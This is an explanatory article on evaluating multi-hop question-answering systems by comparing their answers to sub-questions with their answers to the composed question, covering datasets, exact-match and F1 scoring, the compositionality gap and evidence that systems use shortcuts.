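# Testing question-answering models on the parts of a multi-hop question and on the whole

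## Multi-hop questions, sub-questions and the systems tested

A multi-hop question is a question whose answer requires joining two or more facts. Researchers use such questions to test whether a question-answering system, a program that takes a question in ordinary language and returns a short answer, can combine facts as well as look them up. One example is "In what year did the band Guns N' Roses perform a promo for a movie in which Arnold Schwarzenegger plays a former New York police detective?" The answer is 1999. Finding it requires knowing that Schwarzenegger plays the former detective in *End of Days* and that Guns N' Roses had a song on that film's soundtrack in 1999.

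This is a two-hop question because answering it requires two facts. It splits into two single-hop sub-questions, one for each fact. The first is which movie has Schwarzenegger in the role of the former detective, and the second is in what year Guns N' Roses performed a promo for *End of Days*. The ordered list of sub-questions is called a decomposition. Together, the sub-questions are equivalent to the original question, which is called the composed question when a system is given it whole. *End of Days* is the bridge entity because it is the answer to the first sub-question and the subject of the second. The composed question describes the film but does not name it.

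Not all multi-hop questions form a chain like this. Min, Zhong and colleagues (2019), in *Multi-hop Reading Comprehension through Question Decomposition and Rescoring*, sorted 184 multi-hop questions by hand and found that 47% were chains. Another 23% asked for something that meets two conditions, such as an actor who appeared both in a certain film and in "The Office". A further 22% compared two things, such as whether Emma Bull or Virginia Woolf was born earlier. These two types can also be split, but no bridge entity connects their sub-questions.

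### What a correct answer leaves open

Tang, Ng and Tung (2020), in *Do Multi-Hop Question Answering Systems Know How to Answer...*, print the two relevant paragraphs that come with the question. "1999" occurs in both, once as the year of the film and once as the year of the song. A system that returns 1999 may have identified the film and then looked for the song, or it may have picked up the year next to the band's name without working out which film the question means. A cue that leads to the right answer without all the facts the question was meant to require is a shortcut, and a score on the composed question alone cannot show whether a system used one.

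The same doubt applies to current language models. In *REALHOP*, Tao, Yuan and colleagues (2026) gave three of them multi-hop questions with the relevant passages, then deleted the evidence for one step at a time and asked again. On HotpotQA, the source of the Guns N' Roses question, deletion turned a correct answer into a wrong one only 16.6% of the time on average. On MuSiQue, a set whose makers tried to rule out shortcuts, the figure was 27.4%. A correct answer is therefore poor evidence that the model took both facts from the passages. The model may still have joined the two facts, because it may have remembered the missing one from its training.

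Asking the sub-questions separately is another way to check how a system reached its answer, since a system that works through the steps should be able to answer each one. In *Understanding and Improving Zero-shot Multi-hop Reasoning in Generative Question Answering*, Jiang, Araki and colleagues (2022) reason that if a system follows the decomposition internally, answering the sub-questions correctly should be a necessary condition, a sufficient condition, or both, for answering the composed question correctly. If it is necessary, the system never gets the whole right with a part wrong, and if it is sufficient, the system never gets the whole wrong with all the parts right. Sufficiency is more demanding, because a system that has both facts must still recognize that the question calls for them and carry the bridge entity from one to the other.

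The premise also implies a limit on overall scores. Trivedi, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2021), in *MuSiQue*, suppose that a system answers each single-hop question correctly with probability *p*, independently of the others. Going step by step, it can then answer a question of *k* hops with probability at most *p*^*k*. With *p* = 0.9, that is 0.81 for two hops and about 0.66 for four. Independence is a strong assumption, since a system that can answer one question about a famous film can probably answer others. Even without it, a system cannot get both sub-questions of a two-hop question right more often than it gets the harder one right. So if its score on the composed questions is higher than its score on either set of sub-questions, it must be answering some composed questions without being able to answer all their parts. Finding out which ones, and how many, requires comparing the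 answers question by question. Tang and colleagues did this with three systems and found many such cases.

### Four kinds of system

The experiments cover several generations of technology, and a wrong answer to a sub-question doesn't mean the same thing in each.

The older systems mark their answer in a text. At their core is a transformer, a neural network that represents each word of its input by a list of numbers, a vector, which also reflects the words around it. Developers first train the network on a large body of general text (pretraining) and then train it further on questions with known answers (fine-tuning). *BERT* (2018) describes how a network of this type marks an answer in a supplied passage. Fine-tuning adds two learned vectors, *S* for the start of an answer and *E* for its end. If *T_i* is the vector of word *i*, then the stretch of text from word *i* to word *j* gets the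 score

*S*·*T_i* + *E*·*T_j*, with *j* ≥ *i*,

and the system returns the stretch with the highest score. For the Guns N' Roses question that should be the single word "1999". Notice that nothing in this calculation puts out *End of Days* on the way. If the network does identify the film, it does so somewhere inside the vectors, where an observer who sees only the answer can't check.

Some systems of this generation do have explicit steps. DecompRC, by Min and colleagues, splits a question into sub-questions, gives them to a single-hop reader, and inserts the first answer into the second sub-question. It tries several ways of splitting the question and keeps the answer from the split that a separate scoring network rates highest.

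A generative system writes its answer instead of marking it. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks* (2020) introduced RAG, a well-known design with two components. A retriever searches a collection for relevant passages, and a generator then uses the question and the passages to write the answer one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Either component can cause a mistake. Jiang and colleagues wanted to study only the generator, so they left out the retriever and supplied passages they had picked for containing the answers.

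A closed-book system gets no passages and answers from what it learned in training. Roberts, Raffel and Shazeer (2020), in *How Much Knowledge Can You Pack Into the Parameters of a Language Model?*, compare this to a student taking a closed-book exam from memory. They fine-tuned versions of T5, a transformer that generates text, with up to 11 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), and the larger versions answered more questions correctly. A system that can only mark text in a passage cannot be tested this way. In closed-book testing, the sub-questions also help to separate missing knowledge from a failure to combine facts. For example, a model that fails on the Guns N' Roses question may have failed because it never learned about the soundtrack.

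Current general-purpose language models need no fine-tuning for the task and can work with or without passages. Whether they write out their steps matters a great deal. A model that first writes "the film is *End of Days*" has turned one hard question into two easier ones, and can use its written intermediate answer in the second. A model that has to reply with the year at once must join the facts internally. Doing this correctly, without writing down the intermediate answer, is called latent composition. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) makes the same distinction in an experiment with questions about people born in the same year. Asking directly for the year tests latent reasoning, while asking first who shares the person's birth year would split the task into two explicit one-hop questions.

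In *Omanic*, Gu, Tong and colleagues (2026) tested models on four-hop questions with four answer options each. GPT-5.4 chose correctly on 49% of them when it answered directly and on 71% when prompted to reason step by step. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 55% and 73%. The questions include arithmetic, so the gain may not come entirely from joining facts.

A model that gives a short answer may still have worked through the steps. Many recent models reason at length before they reply, and the user may see little of that reasoning. *Decomposed Prompting Does Not Fix Knowledge Gaps* (Madhwal, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) ran GPT-5.1 at medium reasoning effort, even for the questions it asked "directly". *Toryx Stratum* (Sánchez, Dehnad and Siero, 2026) used GPT-6.1 and Claude Opus 5.5 with reasoning enabled where it could not be turned off. Results from such runs show what the model can do with hidden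 reasoning, and may reveal little about latent composition.

### Exact match and F1

Comparing a model's performance on the parts of a question and on the whole requires scoring every answer. The two most common measures, exact match and token-level F1, go back to *SQuAD* (2016), which introduced a large set of reading questions about Wikipedia. Exact match gives an answer full credit if it is identical to a reference answer and no credit otherwise. Token-level F1 gives partial credit for shared words. Both ignore punctuation and the articles "a", "an" and "the". If a question has several reference answers, the best match counts, and the score for a whole question set is the average over its questions.

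Suppose a system answers the first sub-question with "End of Days (film)" and the reference is "End of Days". Exact match is 0. For F1, three of the four words in the system's answer also occur in the reference, so precision is 3/4. All three words of the reference occur in the answer, so recall is 3/3 = 1. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 2 × 0.75 × 1 / 1.75 ≈ 0.86.

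Any human reader would accept this answer. Under exact match, however, a system that answered everything else correctly would be recorded as missing a step. F1 can also give credit to wrong answers. If the right answer is "30 May 1999", the wrong answer "31 May 1999" scores 0.67 because it shares two of the three words.

Exact match is especially likely to mark correct answers wrong when systems write their own answers. Roberts and colleagues checked 150 T5 answers that the automatic scoring had marked wrong. Twenty were correct but phrased differently from the reference, such as "Katherine Kiernan Maria Mulgrew" where the reference had "Kate Mulgrew". In another 20 cases the list of reference answers was incomplete, and 17 questions had no definite answer without more context. The other 93 answers, or 62%, were real mistakes.

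Exact match and F1 scores still differ widely for the newest models. Sánchez and colleagues report 63.3% exact match and 80.1% F1 for Claude Opus 5.5 on 300 HotpotQA questions, and 58.0% and 74.5% on 300 from MuSiQue. These averages don't show how much of the gap comes from correct answers in the wrong form and how much from partly wrong answers. Some recent studies therefore use another language model to judge answers. Madhwal and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Flash judge whether two answers mean the same thing, with fixed rules for units, aliases, numbers and dates.

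### Three sets of questions

Most of the experiments draw on three collections.

For *HotpotQA*, Yang, Qi and colleagues (2018) paid crowd workers to write roughly 113,000 questions, most of them while looking at a pair of linked Wikipedia paragraphs. In the version discussed here, each question comes with its two relevant paragraphs mixed with eight distracting ones, found by searching for words from the question. For the Guns N' Roses question, one distracting paragraph is about *True Lies*, another Schwarzenegger film.

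In *The Web as a Knowledge-base for Answering Complex Questions*, Talmor and Berant (2018) introduced ComplexWebQuestions, a dataset of 34,689 questions. They started from simple questions paired with formal database queries, used a program to make the queries more complex, and paid crowd workers to put the results into natural English. About 45% of the questions are chains, such as "On which continent do people speak Limonese Creole?", another 45% combine conditions, and the rest ask for a superlative or a comparison.

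MuSiQue has about 25,000 questions of two to four hops, each with 20 paragraphs. Trivedi and colleagues composed them from existing single-hop questions, so the dataset includes their decompositions. For example, "Who succeeded the first President of Namibia?" splits into "Who was the first President of Namibia?" and "Who succeeded Sam Nujoma?" The researchers also discarded pairs in which a trained model could answer the second question too well with the bridge entity (here, Sam Nujoma) masked.

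### Two directions of mismatch

When the answers to the parts and to the whole don't fit together, the mismatch can run in either of two directions.

In a whole-right, part-wrong case, the system answers the composed question correctly but gets at least one sub-question wrong. Tang and colleagues illustrate this with the Guns N' Roses question. The system answers 1999 to both the composed question and the second sub-question, but wrongly picks *True Lies* when asked for the film. The correct final answer needs explaining because the system apparently couldn't identify the film.

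In a parts-right, whole-wrong case, the system answers every sub-question correctly and still gets the composed question wrong. For example, it might name *End of Days*, give 1999 as the year of its promo, and then answer the composed question with 1994, the year of *True Lies*. Its failure to combine the two facts is what needs explaining, since it supplied both correctly. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) describes this gap between recalling facts and composing them as persistent in language models.

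## Building the test and counting the outcomes

Comparing a system's answers to the parts and to the whole requires sub-questions with known answers. HotpotQA gives the answer to each composed question, the relevant paragraphs and the sentences that support the answer, but it doesn't break the question into sub-questions. For a study published in conference proceedings in April 2021, Tang and colleagues created sub-questions and answers for 1,000 chain questions, partly by program and partly by hand. Other researchers have since tested their own systems on the same 1,000 questions, so the way the sub-questions and answers were created affects their results too.

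### From one question to three

The program first splits the composed question, using a component that Tang and colleagues borrowed from DecompRC, a system that answers questions by splitting them. Min and colleagues designed the component around the observation that a sub-question can usually be made by copying a stretch of the original question and editing it lightly. The component therefore only has to predict where to cut, which it can learn from 400 annotated questions, 200 that are chains and 200 that combine two conditions.

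BERT first turns the *n* words of the question into *n* vectors, which form the rows of a matrix *U*. A learned matrix *W* has one column for each cut. Multiplying the two and normalizing gives a table of probabilities,

*Y* = softmax(*UW*),

where *Y_ij* is the probability that cut *j* falls at word *i*. The component then picks the positions, in order from left to right, whose probabilities have the highest product.

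Three cuts divide a chain question. Cut 1 marks the start of the phrase that describes the bridge entity, cut 2 falls inside that phrase, and cut 3 marks its end. Fixed rules then turn the pieces into two sub-questions. The first is the phrase between cut 1 and cut 3, with the article shortly before cut 2 changed to "which". The second is the original question with the whole phrase replaced by a placeholder for the first answer. For example, in "Which team does the player named 2015 Diamond Head Classic's MVP play for?", the phrase runs from "the player" to "MVP". The sub-questions are therefore "Which player named 2015 Diamond Head Classic's MVP?" and "Which team does ANS play for?", where ANS is the placeholder.

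In the Guns N' Roses question, the cuts separate "a movie" from the words about the band before it and the words about Schwarzenegger after it. The rules then produce "Which movie starring Arnold Schwarzenegger as a former New York Police detective?" A person later corrected the grammar by changing "starring" to "stars".

The next step is to find the bridge entity, which will fill the placeholder. Of the two linked Wikipedia paragraphs behind each of these questions, one mentions the title of the other, and that title is probably the bridge entity. The program chooses between the two titles by three rules:

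1. If only one title occurs in the other paragraph, that title is the bridge entity.
2. If neither title occurs in the other paragraph, the program takes the one that shares more text with it, since the paragraph may use a different name for the same thing.
3. If each title occurs in the other paragraph, the program takes the one that is absent from both the composed question and its answer. A bridge entity is unlikely to appear in either.

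If the rules pick out neither title, or both, the program does not identify a bridge entity. Rule 1 is enough in the Guns N' Roses case because the paragraph on the song "Oh My God" mentions *End of Days*, while the paragraph on the film does not mention the song. The second sub-question has the same answer as the composed question, here 1999, so the program does not need to search for it.

Finally, human annotators checked the examples. For each one, they saw the composed question, both sub-questions, all the answers and the two relevant paragraphs. They first threw out questions that had a wrong answer or did not need two facts, then corrected any faulty sub-questions or answers. They continued until they had 1,000 verified examples. The study does not report how many examples were rejected or corrected, and some errors may remain.

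### Eight patterns

Tang and colleagues chose three systems that were among the best on HotpotQA in 2019 and had public code. DFGN (Dynamically Fused Graph Network) connects the entities mentioned in the paragraphs into a graph and passes information along the connections. CogQA also builds a graph, adding entities and possible answers step by step as it reads. The third system was DecompRC itself. Each system answered all 3,000 questions and received the same ten paragraphs for a composed question as for its two sub-questions.

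By exact match, DFGN answered 58.1% of the composed questions correctly, 54.6% of the first sub-questions and 49.3% of the second. CogQA scored 53.2%, 58.6% and 54.0%. These averages already indicate a problem with DFGN, which did better on the composed questions than on either set of sub-questions. CogQA did a little better on each set of sub-questions than on the composed questions, as one would expect of a system that works through the steps.

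Comparing the answers question by question leads to a different conclusion. Each of the three answers is either right (R) or wrong (W), so there are eight possible patterns. The letters in the table refer to the composed question, the first sub-question and the second sub-question, in that order. The numbers are percentages of the 1,000 examples, scored by exact match.

| Pattern | DFGN | DecompRC | CogQA |
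|---|---|---|---|
| RRR | 23.0 | 31.3 | 26.7 |
| RRW | 9.7 | 7.2 | 5.8 |
| RWR | 17.9 | 19.1 | 17.8 |
| RWW | 7.5 | 5.5 | 2.9 |
| WRR | 4.9 | 3.0 | 3.6 |
| WRW | 17.0 | 18.6 | 22.5 |
| WWR | 3.5 | 3.4 | 5.9 |
| WWW | 16.5 | 11.9 | 14.8 |

Each column adds up to 100, and the rows are consistent with the average scores, with one exception. DecompRC's patterns imply 60.1% on the first sub-questions, but the table of averages gives 61%. The difference is too small to matter below.

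The whole-right, part-wrong cases are RRW, RWR and RWW. For DFGN they come to 9.7 + 17.9 + 7.5 = 35.1 points, out of 58.1 points of correct composed answers. The rate is

(RRW + RWR + RWW) / (RRR + RRW + RWR + RWW) = 35.1 / 58.1 = 60.4%.

When DFGN answered the composed question correctly, it got at least one of the parts wrong 60.4% of the time. The rate was 50.4% for DecompRC and 49.8% for CogQA. Tang and colleagues call this the model failure rate. They do not calculate a rate for the opposite mismatch, in which a model gets the parts right but the composed question wrong. The rates for it below, and the confidence intervals, are new calculations from their published tables.

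### Three denominators for one count

Only the pattern WRR covers cases where a model answers both parts correctly but gets the whole question wrong. DFGN does this on 49 questions, or 4.9% of the total. Whether that is few or many depends on which set of questions is used as the denominator.

Cases of this kind make up 4.9% of all questions, which is how often someone who asks DFGN such questions will encounter one. This rate makes the problem look minor.

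Of the composed questions DFGN gets wrong, it answers both parts correctly in 11.7% (4.9 / 41.9). In the other 88.3%, it gets at least one part wrong, so a missing fact could explain the error.

Divided by the questions with both parts right, 4.9 / (23.0 + 4.9), it is 17.6%. This is the compositionality gap:

WRR / (RRR + WRR) = 4.9 / 27.9 = 17.6%.

The gap estimates how often a system fails to join two facts when it has shown that it can supply both. Of the three rates, it is the most suitable for studying how systems join facts, because it excludes questions where the system lacked at least one of them. The gap is 8.7% for DecompRC (3.0 / 34.3) and 11.9% for CogQA (3.6 / 30.3).

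The choice of denominator can reverse a ranking. WRR cases make up 8.1% of DecompRC's wrong composed answers and 7.7% of CogQA's, so CogQA appears slightly better at joining facts by this measure, but it appears worse by the compositionality gap. DecompRC makes fewer errors of every kind, so its few WRR cases are divided by a smaller total and form a larger share.

The compositionality gap is limited by its small sample, because it is calculated only on questions for which a system answers both parts correctly. The gap is 49 out of 279 cases for DFGN (95% confidence interval about 13% to 22%), 30 out of 343 for DecompRC (6% to 12%) and 36 out of 303 for CogQA (8% to 16%). DFGN is probably worse than DecompRC, but the data hardly distinguish DecompRC from CogQA. The systems are also compared on different questions. A stronger system will answer both parts of harder questions, so its gap is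 measured on a harder task.

Deng, Zhu and colleagues (2022), in *Prompt-based Conservation Learning for Multi-hop Question Answering*, counted the same eight patterns for two later systems, their own PCL and the older HGN. PCL got both parts right on 45.3% of the questions and answered the composed question correctly in 96.25% of those cases, so its compositionality gap is 3.75%. Its whole-right, part-wrong rate is still 40.9% (30.2 / 73.8). For HGN the two rates are 6.6% and 41.9%, but its patterns add up to 68.0% correct composed answers, and the figure in another table of the same study is 71.0%. By 2022, then, the best systems of this type rarely failed on questions whose parts they could answer, but they still answered many questions correctly without getting both parts right.

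### A looser score

All these rates depend on exact match, which demands three perfectly worded answers before an example can count as RRR. While going through the errors, Tang and colleagues noticed that many answers marked wrong were acceptable, such as "1986 to 2013" where the reference was "from 1986 to 2013". They therefore scored everything a second time with a rule they call partial match. An answer counts as right if

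- its F1 is above 0.8, or
- its F1 is above 0.6 and either the answer contains the reference or the reference contains the answer.

The answer "End of Days (film)", which has an F1 of 0.86 against "End of Days", now passes. The wrong date "31 May 1999" still fails against "30 May 1999", because its F1 is 0.67 and neither date contains the other. But a long answer with one wrong word can pass. For example, "from 12 May 1986 to 2014" shares five of its six words with "from 12 May 1986 to 2013", which gives an F1 of 0.83. One of the pairs that Tang and colleagues list as partial matches also fails the rule as printed, because "The company Mondelez International" has an F1 of 0.67 against "Mondelez International, Inc." and neither string contains the other.

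The following table repeats both calculations under each score.

| Rate | DFGN | DecompRC | CogQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole-right, part-wrong, exact match | 35.1 / 58.1 = 60.4% | 31.8 / 63.1 = 50.4% | 26.5 / 53.2 = 49.8% |
| Whole-right, part-wrong, partial match | 34.8 / 71.1 = 48.9% | 29.6 / 77.0 = 38.4% | 26.0 / 66.9 = 38.9% |
| Compositionality gap, exact match | 4.9 / 27.9 = 17.6% | 3.0 / 34.3 = 8.7% | 3.6 / 30.3 = 11.9% |
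| Compositionality gap, partial match | 4.2 / 40.5 = 10.4% | 4.0 / 51.4 = 7.8% | 4.5 / 45.4 = 9.9% |

Under the looser score, every rate falls. The whole-right, part-wrong rate drops by 11 or 12 points for each system, so wording accounts for a good part of the missing steps counted under exact match. Most of that rate remains, though, and between 38% and 49% of the correct composed answers still have a wrong part.

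The numerators behind these rates hardly change. For DFGN, whole-right, part-wrong cases make up 35.1% of examples under exact match and 34.8% under partial match, though some of the examples differ. When partial match accepts a sub-answer that exact match rejected, an example can leave the group and become RRR. When it accepts a composed answer, an example that exact match marked wrong throughout can join. These changes roughly cancel out, and the rate falls because the share of correct composed answers grows from 58.1% to 71.1%.

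Partial match also lowers the compositionality gap. For DecompRC and CogQA, the share of WRR cases among all questions rises, from 3.0% to 4.0% and from 3.6% to 4.5%, because partial match accepts more sub-answers. Their gaps still fall because many more questions now have both parts right. The clear difference between the systems disappears too. DFGN's gap was twice DecompRC's under exact match, but under partial match the three gaps lie within 2.6 points of each other, which is no more than chance could produce. DFGN's poor result seems to have been largely due to how it worded its answers.

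### Correct answers and matching answers

The eight patterns compare each answer with a reference. Another option is to compare the system's answers with each other and ignore the reference.

Let *M*(*x*) be the system's answer to question *x*. Let *q* be the composed question, *q*₁ the first sub-question, and *q*₂(·) the second sub-question with a blank where the bridge entity goes. The chain answer is what the system reaches by going step by step on its own:

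chain answer = *M*(*q*₂(*M*(*q*₁))).

The agreement rate is the share of the *N* questions on which the direct answer and the chain answer match:

agreement rate = (1/*N*) × the number of questions for which *M*(*q*) ≡ *M*(*q*₂(*M*(*q*₁))),

where ≡ means "is the same answer as". Jiang and colleagues compute it this way for two fine-tuned systems, which agree with themselves on 36% and 65% of questions. Madhwal and colleagues call a similar measure consistency. When they go step by step, they send each sub-question in a separate call, so the model cannot see the composed question and copy its earlier answer.

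In the test of Tang and colleagues, the blank in the second sub-question always holds the correct bridge entity *b*, and the system gives *M*(*q*₂(*b*)). It can get that right after failing the first step. The chain answer is different because the system fills the blank with its own first answer, so a mistake in the first step carries over to the second. UnifiedQA, the closed-book system that Jiang and colleagues tested, answered about 49% of second sub-questions correctly with the correct entity filled in, and about 32% when it had to use its own first answer.

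Four made-up sets of replies to the Guns N' Roses question show how correctness and agreement can differ. The correct bridge entity is *End of Days* and the correct year is 1999.

| Case | Composed question | First sub-question | Second, with *End of Days* filled in | Chain answer | Pattern | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1999 | *End of Days* | 1999 | 1999 | RRR | yes |
| B | 1994 | *True Lies* | 1999 | 1994 | WWR | yes |
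| C | 1999 | *True Lies* | 1999 | 1994 | RWR | no |
| D | 1994 | *End of Days* | 1999 | 1999 | WRR | no |

Two of the four direct answers are correct and two agree with the chain answer, but only the one in case A does both. In case B, the model picks the wrong film and gives that film's year both times, so its answers are consistent but wrong. In case C, the direct answer is correct, but the model's own steps lead to a different answer.

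Case C also shows a difficulty with chains. After the wrong first answer, the model has to answer in what year Guns N' Roses performed a promo for *True Lies*, a question with no correct answer. A model that relies on the film will answer 1994. One that relies on the band's name may answer 1999, and case C would then count as agreement even though the first answer was just as wrong. The eight patterns therefore only set limits on the agreement rate. For DFGN, the rate is at least 23.0%, because the answers agree when both parts and the whole are right. It is at most 85.4%, because RRW and WRR must be disagreements, with one of the two answers right and the other wrong. For the remaining patterns, one would have to run the chain to find out whether the answers agree.

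A model can have a high agreement rate and poor accuracy. In *Measuring Compositional Consistency for Video Question Answering*, Gandhi, Gul and colleagues (2022) split 2.3 million questions about short videos into an average of 11.5 sub-questions each and checked whether a model's answers contradict each other. For example, a model that answers yes to "Is the person touching something?" should also answer yes when asked whether there is a person. In all three models they tested, the question sets with more consistent answers were somewhat less accurate, with correlations between −0.21 and −0.53. They trace the strongest correlation to one model's tendency to answer no, which avoids most contradictions but was usually wrong. The negative correlation may be specific to these models and to yes-or-no questions, but it shows that agreement shouldn't be used as a measure of correctness without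 checking that the two go together.

### Replacing a part with the model's own answer

Chen, Phang and colleagues (2023), in *Two Failures of Self-Consistency in the Multi-Step Reasoning of LLMs*, used a related measure that combines correctness and agreement. They asked the model to solve a smaller problem contained in a prompt, then replaced that part of the prompt with the model's answer. A model that names *Everything Everywhere All At Once* as the best movie of 2022 should give the same running time whether it is asked about "the best movie of 2022" or about the film by name.

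They call a model compositionally consistent on a prompt if its answer to the smaller problem, *M*(*q*₁), is correct and its answer to the full prompt, *M*(*q*), matches its answer after the replacement, *M*(*q*₂(*M*(*q*₁))). If only one condition holds, the model is inconsistent. If neither holds, the case counts as neither consistent nor inconsistent, because they reason that a wrong answer to the smaller problem implies nothing about the larger one. Among the made-up replies above, case A is consistent, cases B and D are inconsistent even though B's two final answers agree, and case C counts as neither.

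Their main experiment used 400 random arithmetic expressions with whole numbers from 1 to 999, nested up to five levels deep. Given (2 × 3) + (6 / 2), a model first evaluates 2 × 3, 6 / 2 and the whole expression. If it gets both parts right, it then evaluates 6 + (6 / 2) and (2 × 3) + 3, and each result should equal its earlier answer for the whole expression. A second experiment had models translate 400 questions about US geography into a formal query language. The researchers checked whether the translation of a phrase such as "city with the most population" reappeared inside the translation of the full question. This condition is easier to meet, so the rate is an upper bound.

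The best models were consistent less than half the time on arithmetic and less than 65% of the time on the geography questions. In arithmetic, 90% of the inconsistencies occurred when the model had the sub-expression right but changed its final answer once that sub-expression was replaced. In the geography task the figure was about 59%, and in the other 41% the model got the part wrong. More accurate models were more consistent, and most models were slightly more accurate than consistent.

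These numbers are out of date, because Chen and colleagues ran their tests between August 2022 and June 2023, on versions of GPT-3 and GPT-4 that had to give the result directly. The low rates partly reflect that long arithmetic in one step was very hard for those models. The method is still useful because it needs no separately written sub-questions when a problem's parts can be identified from its form.

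### Similar names for different rates

Studies that compare a model's answers to the parts of a question with its answers to the whole often use the same words for different quantities, so comparing percentages across studies can be very misleading. The DFGN figures show how much the definition matters.

Summaries of a single study can mix measures. In describing Tang and colleagues' study, the survey *Multi-hop Question Answering* (2022) reports that at least one sub-question was answered wrongly in about 50–60% of the correctly answered questions, and that about 10% of the questions with both sub-questions right were answered wrongly. The first figure matches the study's exact-match results. The second is closer to its partial-match results, where the rate is 7.8% to 10.4%, than to its exact-match results, where it reaches 17.6%.

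The term "compositionality gap" has at least three meanings. The text of *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?* (Khandelwal and Pavlick, 2025) defines it as the proportion of examples for which a model gets both steps right and the composition wrong. Taken literally, this means dividing by all examples, which gives 4.9% for DFGN. The caption of the paper's results chart divides by only the examples with all steps right, which gives 17.6%, and the paper's gaps for individual models are calculated this way. *Composition Collapse* (Yu, Xing and colleagues, 2026) describes the gap as the drop from single-hop to multi-hop accuracy. DFGN averages 52.0% on the sub-questions and 58.1% on the composed questions, so this gap would be minus 6 points, even though DFGN got 49 composed questions wrong despite answering both parts correctly. Shortcuts raise the score on composed questions and hide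 failures to join facts. The "integration gap" in *Where Does Composition Break?* (2026), a study of models that match images with text, also compares average accuracy on the parts with average accuracy on the whole, so a similar effect could hide failures there.

Another possible baseline is the product of the accuracies on the parts. *Not All LLM Reasoners Are Created Equal* (2024) joins pairs of school mathematics problems so that the answer to one is a number needed in the other. If a model solves the two kinds of problem with accuracies *S*₁ and *S*₂, it should solve *S*₁ × *S*₂ of the joined problems, and the "reasoning gap" is the difference between its actual score and that product. The formula assumes that success on one part is independent of success on the other. This is surprisingly close to true in Tang and colleagues' data, where the product for DFGN is 0.546 × 0.493 = 26.9%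 and the model had both parts right on 27.9% of questions. But DFGN's score on the composed questions is 31 points above the product. The baseline makes sense only where a model can't reach the final answer without the parts, which is plausible when a part's answer is a number that has to be calculated, but doubtful for HotpotQA.

Other studies keep the count of WRR cases but divide it differently. In *Do Language Models Reason Across Languages?*, Meng, Mohammed and Monz (2026) reuse the questions of Tang and colleagues and divide by the wrong composed answers to get a "compositional failure ratio", which would be 11.7% for DFGN. For the opposite mismatch, their "unfaithfulness ratio" divides by the correct composed answers, as the model failure rate does. Gandhi and colleagues' "right for the wrong reasons" measure divides the same count by the questions with at least one wrong part, which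 gives how often a model succeeds despite a wrong part. For DFGN that is 35.1 / 72.1 = 48.7%, compared with a model failure rate of 60.4%.

Finally, studies differ in how they decide that a model knows a part. Tang and colleagues ask each sub-question once. Yu and colleagues argue that a single correct answer may be luck, so they also require the model to answer several rewordings of the question consistently. This requirement removed 15–44% of the cases that had passed on the sub-questions alone and lowered the measured rate of failure to join facts by 2.5 to 9.8 points, depending on the model.

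Wang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Solving Every Step Is Not Enough*, use a more lenient standard for solving the parts and a stricter one for failing the whole. They gave six models mathematics problems that another model had divided into intermediate steps, and counted a step as solved if one of eight attempts succeeded. A problem falls into their "composition gap" if the model solves every step alone but fails the full problem in all eight attempts, even when given the list of steps and their answers. This happened on 33–48% of the problems, or on 24–37% after they removed probable grading errors. These are shares of all problems, so the share among problems whose steps were all solved must be higher. However, the 354 problems were chosen because one model had solved the parts and failed the whole. The share could be far lower on an ordinary sample, and neither range can be compared with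 DFGN's 17.6%.

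## When the whole is right and a part is wrong

In 50–60% of the cases where DFGN, DecompRC and CogQA answered a composed question correctly, they got at least one sub-question wrong. Tang and colleagues conclude that these systems learned to answer the questions without going through the steps. The argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. A system that works through the steps of a question can answer each step when asked about it separately.
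2. This system cannot answer one of the steps.
3. So it did not work through the steps.

The conclusion follows if both premises are true, but either can be false. A system may give the right answer to a step in wording that is scored as wrong, which makes premise 2 false. It may also use a fact to reach the final answer and still fail a separate question about that fact, which makes premise 1 false.

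Even if the system did not follow the expected steps, the sub-question test does not show what it did instead. It may have used a shortcut, or it may have joined the same facts in a different order. For the Guns N' Roses question, a reader could start from the band, find a song of theirs on a film soundtrack, and then check that Schwarzenegger plays a former detective in that film. This reader uses both facts without having to work out from the role alone which film the question means. The claim that systems use shortcuts therefore needs separate evidence, much of which is older than the sub-question test.

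### Matching words near the answer

Tang and colleagues noticed that, in the mismatches, the words around the answer in the passage were often very similar to the words of the second sub-question. A system may pick up the year next to the band's name, which would explain how it can answer 1999 and still name *True Lies* when asked for the film.

Ho, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *Analyzing the Effectiveness of the Underlying Reasoning Tasks in Multi-hop Question Answering*, give a rule for counting such cases. They take the five words on each side of the answer and drop common words such as "in" and "the". Let *S* be the set of words that remain and *O* the words in *S* that also occur in the question. A question has a word-overlap shortcut if

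|*O*| ≥ 2 and |*O*| / |*S*| ≥ 0.65.

In the Guns N' Roses passage, *S* contains "Guns", "N'", "Roses", "released" and "soundtrack". The first three also occur in the question, so the ratio is 3/5 = 0.60, just below the threshold, and the rule misses the question that Tang and colleagues use to illustrate word matching. It still finds a shortcut in 151 of 715 chain questions from HotpotQA, or 21%. In 2WikiMultihopQA, whose questions come from templates, it finds only 56 in 5,791, or 1%.

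A system that uses word matching to find 1999 near "Guns N' Roses" should fail on the first sub-question but succeed on the second, which contains the same words. This is the most common whole-right, part-wrong pattern for all three systems, but it makes up only 51% of DFGN's mismatches, 60% of DecompRC's and 67% of CogQA's. In the rest, the system got the second sub-question wrong, even though that question has the same answer as the composed question and names the bridge entity. Word matching alone does not explain why a system would miss this easier question after answering the composed one correctly.

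### Withholding text

In 2019 and 2020, three groups tested for shortcuts by preventing a system from seeing or combining all the facts. If the system still answers correctly, the question did not require combining them.

Min, Wallace and colleagues (2019), in *Compositional Questions Do Not Necessitate Multi-hop Reasoning*, built a version of BERT that reads each of the ten HotpotQA paragraphs separately. For each paragraph, it produces an answer and a score for how likely the paragraph is to contain no answer. It then returns the answer from the paragraph with the lowest score. This system cannot carry a bridge entity from one paragraph to another, yet it reached 67 F1. DFGN and DecompRC, two of the systems that Tang and colleagues later examined, scored only slightly higher, with 68 and 70 on HotpotQA's hidden test set.

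People can also answer multi-hop questions without the information needed for one of the parts. The researchers gave graduate students 200 chain questions without the paragraph that identifies the bridge entity. The students scored 82 F1, compared with 87 for a group that saw every paragraph.

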